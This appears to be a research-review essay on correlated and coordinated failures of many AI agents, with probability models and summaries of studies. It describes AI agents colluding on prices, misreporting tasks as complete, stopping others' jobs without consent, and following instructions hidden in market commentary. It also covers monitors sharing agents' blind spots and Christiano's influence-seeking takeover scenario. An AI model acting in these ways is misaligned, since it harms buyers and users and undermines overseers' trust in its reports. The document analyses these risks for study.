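### The chance of at least one failure

People often argue that with enough copies of an AI system, something is bound to go wrong. The formula behind this argument starts from the same expression as the rule of three: n independent attempts all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

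With p = 1% and n = 100, the result is 63%. This is correct if the attempts are independent, for example if 1% of orders contain an ambiguous part number that confuses the agent, and 100 agents receive unrelated orders.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses a continuous version of the formula, 1 − e^(−ξX), in an economic model where several firms rely on the same software service. Incidents become more frequent as X, the total amount of diversion by AI agents, rises, and each may independently disrupt the service for everyone. The formula is valid here because the incidents are independent, even though the loss is shared. It would not be valid if all the incidents came from one flaw in the agents' base model.

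The formula is misleading when p reflects uncertainty about something all the copies share. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its base model has a disposition to defraud suppliers whenever it can avoid detection. If the model has the disposition, all 100 copies will commit fraud when they get the chance, and if it doesn't, none will. Assuming they all get the chance, the probability of at least one fraud is 1%, the same as for a single copy.

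If 100 systems each have a 1% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is one whether they fail independently or share a disposition, because expected values add. With independent failures, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure, and an average of 1.6 failures when there are any. With a shared disposition, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail, and adding more copies increases the number that would fail together but not the chance that they do.

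In many real cases, failure will depend on both a disposition that all copies share and the situation each copy meets. The last column of the next table shows the results for a 1% chance that the model has the disposition and, if it does, a 5% chance that each copy meets a situation that triggers it.

| Number of copies | Independent draws | Shared disposition | Shared disposition with a 5% trigger |
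|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 0.40% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1% | 1% |

In the mixed case, more copies raise the chance of at least one fraud, because each might meet the trigger. But the chance can never exceed 1%, the probability that the disposition exists. Someone who is already sure that the model has a dangerous disposition with a rare trigger can reasonably expect at least one of a million copies to meet that trigger, but the number of copies is not evidence that the disposition exists.

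The formula also overstates the chance of at least one failure when copies share an uncertain failure rate. If the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, it averages 1%. Using that average, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one failure among 100 copies, but the actual chance is 43%. Palaisti proves a related result for a standard model of loan defaults. For a given p, a higher correlation raises both the chance that no one defaults and the chance that everyone does.

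An experiment in *agent-risk* (2026) shows the error on a small scale. One AI agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, then another took over its files and continued. Across 1,600 such relays, treating the two agents as independent overstated by 6.6 percentage points the chance that at least one would violate policy.

Before using the formula, an analyst should therefore count the new draws, which may be far fewer than the copies. Another copy of the same base model adds no new draw about that model's dispositions, but a different base model might. If four base models each had an independent 1% chance of the disposition to defraud, the chance that at least one had it would be 3.9%. If their developers used similar data and training methods, a disposition in one model would make it more likely in the others, and that chance would fall between 1% and 3.9%.

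## Measuring how often different AI systems fail alike

Using four base models instead of one makes a trillion-dollar loss far less likely, but only if the four rarely fail for the same reason. Researchers have mostly studied this by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. They have found a lot of overlap, although how much depends on the measure.

### Four measures of shared mistakes

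Suppose a developer tests two base models on the same 1,000 purchase orders, each with one right supplier and three wrong ones. Each model chooses wrongly on 100 orders. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 orders. Instead, both are wrong on 40, and on 24 of those 40 they choose the same wrong supplier.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
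| Agreement when both are wrong | 24/40 | 60% | How often both are wrong |
| Error correlation | (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09 | 0.33 | Whether the models make the same mistake |
| Chance-adjusted agreement | (0.864 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813) | 0.27 | Whether some orders are harder than others |
| Residual correlation | Error correlation after allowing for difficulty | About 0 | Shared faults that look like difficulty |

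The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong can be high even if they almost never fail together. If they were both wrong on only one order and chose the same supplier for it, the rate would be 100%.

Chance-adjusted agreement corrects for the fact that two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

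*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. In the example, the models agree on 864 orders (840 that both get right and 24 on which both make the same mistake), while independent models would agree on about 813. CAPA can also use the probability each model gives to each answer, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

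The residual correlation could be zero if, for example, 100 of the orders were hard and each model failed on 62 of those and 38 of the 900 easy ones. Two models that failed independently at those rates would both be wrong on about 38 hard orders and 2 easy ones, which accounts for all 40 joint failures. The companies would still lose money on those 40 orders.

### Mistakes on multiple-choice questions

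Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models in three datasets.

| Dataset | Models | Items | Similarity of errors | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | 42% agreement when both are wrong | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | 60% agreement when both are wrong | 33% |
| Job applications | 20 | 1,800 pairs of a résumé and a job | Correlation of about 0.65 for typical models from different companies | 0 |

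The chance figures for the two leaderboards assume that models are equally likely to choose each wrong answer. On Helm, each question has three wrong answers, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. But if one wrong answer is a common misconception, even unrelated models will often choose it, and some of the agreement above 33% is due to the questions rather than to similarities between the models.

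More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often when both were wrong. Sharing a developer added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

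Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, compared models from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so the researchers did not think difficulty explained the trend. But errors in the answer key could contribute to it. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are marked as making the same mistake. These false mistakes make up a larger share of the best models' recorded mistakes, because those models make few real ones.

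Shared mistakes also make AI systems worse at checking one another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge inflated the scores of less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). If AI monitors made similar mistakes to the purchasing agents they checked, they would tend to miss the failures that many agents share.

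Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. With random rankings, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those 20% were probably unsuitable for the job, and even perfect rankings would have excluded them everywhere. The simulation therefore measures how often the models made the same decision, whether or not that decision was a mistake.

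### Programs with the same bugs

Models get many leaderboard questions wrong, whereas a purchasing agent in the running example fails about once in a million purchases. Common mistakes on a test may not be good evidence about rare failures in reliable systems. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) studied rarer failures in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They asked AI coding agents to write the same missile-defence program, which decides whether to launch an interceptor, in three programming languages. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 preliminary tests and ran each one on a million random inputs.

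Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, and the average was 387 failures per million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different coding agents and both had some failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many had the same bug, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

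Programs written by people can also fail alike. The experiment repeats one from 1986 in which programmers working separately at two universities wrote programs that failed together more often than they would have by chance.

When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, average failures still fell from 387 to 131 per million. But the worst groups failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of the three programs had the same bug.

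### Forecasts and writing style

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each forecast was a probability, and the error was that probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). The correlation between two models' errors, averaged over the pairs of models, was 0.77. Spiro concluded that the three models were almost a single source.

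The figure is much less striking than it looks, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. If half the events happen, two forecasters who independently choose every probability at random between 0% and 100% will have errors with a correlation of 0.75. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and the variance of each set of forecasts is 0.083, so the correlation is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083). Kim and colleagues' correlation for job applications has a milder form of this problem, because they subtracted the same human rating from both models' scores.

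All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Spiro also checked whether these errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Their forecasts moved towards the eventual outcomes, but Spiro detected no extra movement towards the models' forecasts. However, with only 179 suitable questions, the study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

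Similarity in how models write may help predict which ones will fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. To measure how much two models' answers had in common, they compared how small a compression program could make the answers together and separately, since texts that share more patterns compress better together. They repeated this with the characters in each answer scrambled, to account for similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often.

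They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs with the most similar writing had an average chance-adjusted score of 0.167 for failing alike, compared with 0.086 for the least similar pairs. The relationship remained after they allowed for the models' capability and the meaning of their answers, and it had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. But it was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.216, so differences in writing accounted for about 5% of the remaining variation in the ranking of joint failures.

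The method needs only a model's outputs, so an outsider could use it on a model whose training is secret. But similar instructions or settings can also produce similar writing, and the method can't distinguish their effects from those of similar training.

### Traders that read the same commentary

Ross and colleagues studied seven models as stock traders in 64 scenarios with different prices, trends and analyst opinions. For each model, they estimated how strongly it traded on the gap between a share's price and its true value, subtracted that response, and correlated the remainder between pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations. Having the same provider made no statistically significant difference.

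Seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the result on providers is weak evidence that the provider doesn't matter. Kim and colleagues found that the developer had a small effect in much larger samples. The leftover behaviour may also have been reasonable, since every model saw the same trends and analyst opinions, and sensible reactions to them would raise the correlation too.

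The researchers then simulated a market for a single share. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. As AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The agents' similar behavior helped in this case because they were mostly right.

In another version, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed estimate of fair value was 25–30% too high. The price now strayed further from the true value as the share of AI traders increased. With only AI traders, the error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Every order moved the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but only 42–68% did when the comments were false, depending on the model.

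The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models follow instructions hidden in their data. Each simulated market used one AI model at a time, so the experiment does not show whether a mixture would have resisted better. Still, the two versions show that a high correlation between agents can reduce harm or increase it, depending on whether their shared information is true.

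### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that most overlap between models' failures comes from question difficulty, much as students who don't copy from each other still tend to fail the hardest exam questions. In data on 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median CAPA was 0.498, but the median residual correlation after adjusting for the difficulty of each question was −0.018. These are different measures, so the adjustment may not account for the whole drop. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to compare. In a new test of ten models on 1,500 fresh questions, a small positive dependence remained.

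This is a small independent study, but Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reach a similar result with stronger methods. Garg was also an author of the study by Kim and colleagues, and the new paper reanalyses data from the same two leaderboards. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In simplified form:

1. Give each model an ability and each question a difficulty.
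2. Choose the values that best predict which models answer which questions correctly.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual result.
4. Correlate what remains between models.

Without question difficulty, the models appeared strongly correlated. Once Jo and colleagues included it, the correlations became much smaller, and some turned slightly negative.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on which models are used to estimate difficulty. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, those models appeared almost independent. As they added models from other developers, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. If every model in a dataset has the same fault, the questions that trigger it just look hard. They also prove that allowing for enough hidden features of the questions can make any pattern of shared errors look independent.

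For the HELM data, the researchers could not tell whether the models were independent or just too similar for the method to detect dependence. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed clusters that seemed to match their origins better than their accuracy or skill at particular subjects. The researchers took this as evidence of real dependence. They advise analysts to decide in advance what counts as an innocent reason for agreement, test a varied set of models, and report results under several reasonable baselines.

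Difficulty can be measured without AI models, which avoids the circularity. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used questions about the logical relationship between two sentences, each question answered by 100 people, and treated a question as harder the more those people disagreed. Nine models from seven families had an average error correlation of 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the average fell to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explained only a small part of the correlation. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such question would be expected.

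Human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what is hard for a machine. A question could be easy for people but hard for every current model, perhaps because the models all learned from similar text. Someone comparing models' abilities might reasonably call this difficulty, but a count of collective harm should treat it as a shared fault, because when every available model gets a question wrong, everyone who relies on one can be harmed.

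Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, show that averaging can barely reduce error even when the residual correlation is zero. They gave 15 small models 529 questions with numerical answers that people can only estimate. On each question, the errors of one model's copies varied independently around that model's average error. Yet averaging the answers of 30 copies typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, because averaging removes the random variation between copies but not the error they share. If the copies had also been right on average for each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

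Correlations in these studies can also be expressed as an equivalent number of independent systems, using the formula from the previous section, N/[1 + (N − 1)r]. The table includes *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of AI judges to check product data for online shops.

| Study | Group | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
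| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | 9 judges from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judges, some from the same family | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Different models are more independent than copies of one model, but still far from fully independent. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so choosing judges from different families reduced it by about a third. Debate between copies doesn't help much either. After three rounds, Fortuna and Bertalanič's agents differed from one another 93% less, but their shared error hardly changed.

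### The dispute over algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farms that all plant one crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises two influential criticisms. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each user and still make society worse off. Bommasani and colleagues found in 2022 that systems with shared components can repeatedly exclude the same people.

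Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the critics have overstated the problem. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They focus on hiring and consider three objections.

The best-known objection to firms sharing one algorithm is that anyone rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is usually fixed. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Under a shared ranking, the runner-up at the first firm becomes the top candidate at the next. Using many algorithms doesn't guarantee anyone a job either, because a person whom every firm ranks second may never be hired. Kim and colleagues' figure of 20% is consistent with this, because it counts people who got no interviews when each firm interviewed a fixed share of applicants and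 doesn't allow for firms moving down their lists to fill vacancies.

A shared algorithm with an extreme bias against a social group could also exclude that whole group. Hedden and Raghavan accept this, but point out that the comparison depends on what we assume about the algorithms. If we know nothing about their biases, any particular group is equally likely to miss out under either arrangement. They add that bias might be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many.

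Another objection concerns people's control over their own prospects. When firms all use one algorithm, applicants can't try their luck elsewhere, and they have a single target to manipulate. Hedden and Raghavan think considerations of control can count for or against using one algorithm. For example, applying to many firms helps more when the firms use different algorithms, and this can favour people with more time and money.

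Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about information more seriously. Several algorithms with independent errors can collectively find better candidates than a single algorithm, even one that is more accurate than any of them. Firms that use different algorithms also try out a wider range of people and learn from the results. In response, Hedden and Raghavan propose combining the algorithms into one ensemble that everyone uses, for instance by averaging their scores. They argue that an ensemble could do at least as well as the separate algorithms, but admit that building one may not be practical.

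Kim and colleagues' simulations partly support both sides. Firms hired the strongest applicants least reliably when they all used the same model. They did best with the newest model from each of several companies. Those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones, so accuracy mattered more than variety. But applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they preferred when all firms used the same model.

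The argument about exclusion does not apply to most kinds of damage, because nothing fixes the number of losses in advance. One company's bad purchase doesn't prevent another from making the same one. An ensemble could also reduce the average loss while making the worst year worse. Suppose everyone in the running example used one ensemble that failed for all of them at once, and that it cut the yearly chance of failure by two thirds, roughly the improvement Ron and colleagues got from voting. The expected loss would fall from $10 billion to about $3.4 billion, but there would be about a 1 in 300 chance each year of losing $1 trillion. With independent agents, that chance is practically zero. Hedden and Raghavan make a good case that monoculture in hiring is less harmful than critics fear, but it gives little reassurance about tail risk.

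### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the analyst wants to know.

| Question | Measure to use |
|---|---|
| If the same situation reached everyone, how many systems would fail? | The number of models that fail on each test case, with no adjustment for difficulty |
| Would their failures push in the same direction? | How often both models make the same mistake, out of all test cases |
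| Would switching some users to another model help? | The error correlation between different models, compared with the correlation between copies of one model |
| Do the models have a fault in common beyond finding the same things hard? | The residual correlation, with difficulty measured independently of the models |

The first row matters most for collective harm. The average correlation between pairs of models can't replace it, because groups with the same average can have very different chances of all failing together. Kim and colleagues recommend that leaderboards track correlations continuously. This would need no new tests, because leaderboards already give many models the same questions.

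The correlations in this section should not be used directly in the variance formula for the running example, because they come from tests in which every model answers the same question, whereas the 200,000 purchasing agents usually handle different orders. A part number that confuses every model will rarely cause failures at many companies at once if few companies need the part. But it could cause thousands of failures if a shortage of another part sends companies looking for this one as a substitute in the same week. An analyst therefore also has to estimate how often the same difficult situation reaches many agents at once.

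### Testing for shared prompts, data and cloud services

Agents can fail together even if their base models have nothing in common. Ross and colleagues divide the behaviour that agents share into a part common to one model family and a part common to all agents in the same environment. Mixing model families reduces only the first part. An analyst can separate the two parts by changing one thing at a time and measuring the joint failure rate after each change.

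For prompts, this means running the same model with identical instructions and then with instructions that different people wrote. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a large prompt effect by accident, because some of their runs used a different version of the prompt. For one model, copies in the same run had a correlation of 0.65 in how their answers deviated from the model's average answer to each question. The correlation almost disappeared when the researchers measured deviations from each run's own average instead.

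An analyst can measure the effect of shared data errors by planting them deliberately. Suppose two purchasing agents each process 100,000 simulated orders, and 2% of the supplier records that each agent reads are false. In one version of the test, the false records affect the same orders for both agents. In the other, the analyst chooses the affected orders separately for each agent. If every false record causes a failure, each agent fails 2,000 times in both versions, but they fail together 2,000 times in the first and only about 40 times in the second. Because the number of errors per agent is the same in both versions, the difference in joint failures comes from sharing the errors.

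Zinner ran an experiment of this type with false evidence and found only a modest effect in an older group of models. The results for a newer group were too imprecise to show whether there was any effect. In a separate test, severely conflicting instructions made joint failures about 4.3 times as common. Zinner does not treat this figure as an estimate of how often such conflicts occur in real use.

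Question-and-answer tests cannot detect a shared dependence on the same cloud service, because a model that is offline doesn't give wrong answers. Ron and colleagues note that their experiment did not cover network outages or crashes of outside tools. To find one, companies would need to list the services that each agent uses, including those their suppliers depend on, and then switch off one service at a time in a controlled drill. Some agents would stop, which might be harmless for an hour. Others might keep using old prices or send the same payment again when the service returned. Other systems can then spread the damage, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a single action could set off failures that continue without further involvement by AI.

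### From test errors to joint damage

Estimating loss from even an accurate measure of shared errors also requires knowing how often the same situation reaches many systems, how often their mistakes lead to actions, and how often safeguards miss those mistakes. The 40 joint failures in the first example would cost nothing if a person checked every order. They could cost more than 40 separate failures if all the companies bought from one fraudulent supplier, or if their orders drove up the price.

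Results from one kind of task may not carry over to another. Tieman and Markou found that similarity in open-ended writing only weakly predicted joint failure on benchmarks. Of the experiments described here, Ross and colleagues' market comes closest to measuring damage, and its results changed direction when the commentary changed. When systems make the same test errors, there is therefore good reason to look for a shared cause, but the overlap is a poor basis for predicting how much money people will lose.

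Records from real deployments would be better evidence, but they accumulate slowly. In the running example, a year of data covers 200,000 agents but only one set of shared conditions, so it gives only one data point for estimating how much the failure rate varies from year to year. Weekly counts would give 52 observations a year and could reveal a flaw that caused a sudden cluster of failures, but they would still miss any shared fault too rare to have occurred yet.

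## Separating coordinated from uncoordinated behaviour

When thousands of AI systems do the same harmful thing on the same day, they may have planned it together, triggered one another, or responded independently to the same input. The losses could look the same in each case. An analyst needs to know which happened, because a failure rate measured on one system may not hold once many systems affect one another.

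### Four patterns

The purchasing agents in the running example could fail in any of these ways:

- Independent failures: one agent misreads a part number, and an agent at another company pays the wrong invoice. The two errors have nothing to do with each other.
- Correlated failures without contact: many agents have the same flaw and trust the same fake supplier, but they never deal with one another.
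- Interaction without a joint aim: one agent buys up a scarce part, so other agents order unsuitable substitutes. None of them is pursuing this result.
- Coordinated behaviour: agents at several companies arrange to approve one another's inflated invoices.

| Pattern | Evidence that would identify it | How the sum changes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | Systems fail together no more often than chance predicts | Expected losses add, and the total varies little from year to year |
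| Correlated failures without contact | Systems still fail together after investigators cut every link between them, but less often when they have different inputs or base models | Expected losses still add if every failure costs the same, but very bad years become more likely |
| Interaction without a joint aim | One system's action precedes another's failure, and cutting the link prevents the second failure | The failure rate itself changes, so rates from isolated systems give the wrong total |
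| Coordinated behaviour | Systems exchange plans or divide up work, and others take over when one stops | The group may do harm that no member could do alone |

Acting at the same time is weak evidence that systems are coordinating, since a shared input can make them act within the same second. Investigators can learn more by replaying the event in a simulation, first without the links between systems and then with different inputs for each system.

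### Why harm can exceed the sum of its parts

Electricity grids keep a reserve for sudden changes in demand. Suppose a grid has 5 gigawatts in reserve and AI systems control batteries in a million homes. If every battery starts drawing 4 kilowatts at the same moment, demand rises by 4 gigawatts and the reserve covers it. If each draws 6 kilowatts, demand rises by 6 gigawatts, which exceeds the reserve and causes a blackout.

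Testing the million batteries one at a time would show no harm at either setting, so adding up the results would give a total of zero. Removing any one battery would have changed nothing, as with the five agents that overloaded a website. At least 166,667 batteries would have had to stay off to prevent the harm.

Suppose a million batteries each draw 6 kilowatts at 6 p.m. on one day in ten, and a blackout costs $1 billion. If their schedules are independent, about 100,000 charge on a typical evening and add only 0.6 gigawatts, too little to cause a blackout. If they all follow the same price forecast, they all charge together on one evening in ten and cause a blackout, so the average loss is $100 million a day. Each battery charges equally often in both cases, and only the timing differs. Unlike the $5 million failures in the running example, charging causes no loss up to a threshold and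 a large loss beyond it, so a shared cause raises the average loss as well as the tail risk.

The batteries that follow the same forecast behave in correlated ways without interacting. They would interact if their charging changed the price and other batteries responded to the change. Coordination could make the outcome worse, but it could also make it better, because batteries that took turns charging would not overload the grid.

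### Similar choices without contact

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) created a small version of the battery problem. Each AI agent had one job to finish before a deadline and could send it to either of two simulated servers. In one test, nine jobs remained for the last round, when server A could process six and server B two. The agents could not message one another. They all saw both an outdated report that A was unavailable and a record showing that A had just completed a job.

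In all 24 trials with Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that also knew how A could recover, all nine agents chose A. Six jobs finished each time and B went unused, although sending seven jobs to A and two to B would have finished eight. When the other eight agents choose A, an agent is certain to finish if it chooses B but has only a two-in-three chance if it joins them. Agents from all five models in the study left some capacity unused after seeing the record of A's success.

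The researchers then gave each agent a number, with no instructions about using it. In some groups every agent had the same number, and in others each had a different one. Every number appeared equally often overall. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, different numbers led agents to spread out and finish more jobs, even though the overall share choosing each server barely changed. Tracking only how often the average agent chose server A would therefore not have shown why work was lost.

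In a programming example from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents on one base model gave a new branch of their code exactly the same name. The shared name is harmless, but it shows how closely copies can agree when they have almost unlimited options. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different models and histories, but still much less than among people.

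### Agents that get in one another's way

Ezaki and colleagues also ran groups of 16 agents with both servers working and a shared report of recent traffic. All 16 agents first chose server A, which could take six jobs. The ten that A rejected all moved to B, which could take two, and the remaining eight went back to A. All 12 groups did this. When the researchers hid the traffic report, the groups finished sooner. The agents exchanged no messages and had no joint plan, but crowding in each round affected their choices in the next.

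This kind of interaction can waste almost all the requests agents send. In one run of an Anthropic experiment, agents managing job queues sent 2.4 million requests to a system with limited capacity, which accepted only 117 jobs.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured how much worse results were when each person had a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in which several users wanted more than a shared resource could provide, and tested up to five models in each of four settings. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served everyone. In another, each user had their own agent, and the agents could send messages. The table shows average results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

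| Setting | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of completed jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for code changes | Value of changes made in time, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen on time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

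In the fourth setting, agents placed group orders and bookings, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. Someone almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid before receiving it. The researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured 73% of the requests, compared with 46% in a rerun without the rule. This is good evidence that paying too early caused many of the failures.

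In the computing-budget setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted also fell with team size, from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Direct messaging didn't always help, either. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without it (81%) than with it (70%) in the runs that allowed a comparison, though agents without it could still leave information in shared patient notes.

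The coordinator sees every user's request from the start, so comparing a group with it does not measure poor cooperation alone. A group's total can also hide harm to its members. In the computing-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with this interference usually scored higher overall.

Unsafe habits can pass between agents too. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat service and control of their own virtual computers, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. The eleven case studies include agents that picked up unsafe practices from other agents. People started most of the agents' actions, so the study is weak evidence about what agents would do among themselves. The study was also designed to find vulnerabilities,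 for which one example is enough, and did not estimate rates. Several agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the computer showed they had not, so an agent's own account is poor evidence for anyone investigating which pattern occurred in an incident.

### Teams that neglect a shared responsibility

Agents that coordinate on a task can still cause harm outside their shared aim. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers designed the task so that no program could meet both goals, and the agents had to choose between safety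 and savings.

In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers that could not contact one another directly. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs, so they missed about 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

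On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore couldn't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. Allowing for those three behaviours reduced the average gap across models from 24 points to 4. This evidence is only suggestive, partly because an AI model that knew each run's result labelled the behaviours. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

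Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Teams did much better when one agent was responsible for the whole program's safety and had authority to change anyone's code, and the manager wrote a safety document for everyone. On the sepsis task, this combination brought every model's teams back to about the level of single agents. More communication is therefore a poor substitute for assigning responsibility. Estimating harm from teams also requires a failure rate measured on teams.

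### Pricing agents

Anthropic also placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game, an economic model in which sellers of the same product compete on price. All the sellers paid the same wholesale price, and each agent aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed direct communication, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

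The private agreement is clearly coordinated behaviour. The case without a channel is less clear, although Anthropic calls it collusion too. Matching prices don't prove that buyers paid too much, because in the standard theory of this game, competition also makes prices match, close to the wholesale cost. Anthropic does not report how high the prices were. A better test would be to make one agent cut its price and watch how the others respond. If they undercut it, they are competing. If they punish the cut for a few rounds and then return to a high price, they are jointly keeping prices high without discussing it.

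The harm to buyers is the difference between the actual and the competitive price, multiplied by the number of sales. If the wholesale price is $10 and all the sellers charge $12, buyers lose up to $2 on each item. None of the agents has malfunctioned, so a register of failures would not include this harm. Auditing a single seller might not help either, because charging $12 is harmless when a competitor charges $10. The analyst has to look at the whole market to calculate the overcharge.

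### Christiano's cascade

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways AI could lead to catastrophe. The first is a gradual loss of human control. The second, which he calls "going out with a bang", combines similar behaviour with interaction:

1. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence would perform well too, because doing its job is a good way to gain influence.
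2. At first, such systems are useful and look harmless. A few fail badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears.
3. People fix the small failures. If they do this well, there may be no medium-sized failure to persuade them that a more expensive solution is necessary.
4. Society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to keep behaving well.
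5. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes a few systems to fail. Their failures make the shock worse, and more systems face conditions unlike those in their training and fail as well. Frightened people add to the breakdown.

AI systems could all stop behaving well at about the same time without agreeing to, because their incentives changed together. Each failure would also make others more likely.

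A simple model shows how a cascade affects the sum. Suppose each failure causes m further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

failures in total, as long as m is less than 1 and most systems are still working. If the running example has 2,000 initial failures and m is 0.5, about 4,000 agents fail and the loss is $20 billion. If m is 0.9, the loss is roughly $100 billion. Once m reaches 1, the cascade can continue until few working agents are left, and the loss could approach $1 trillion.

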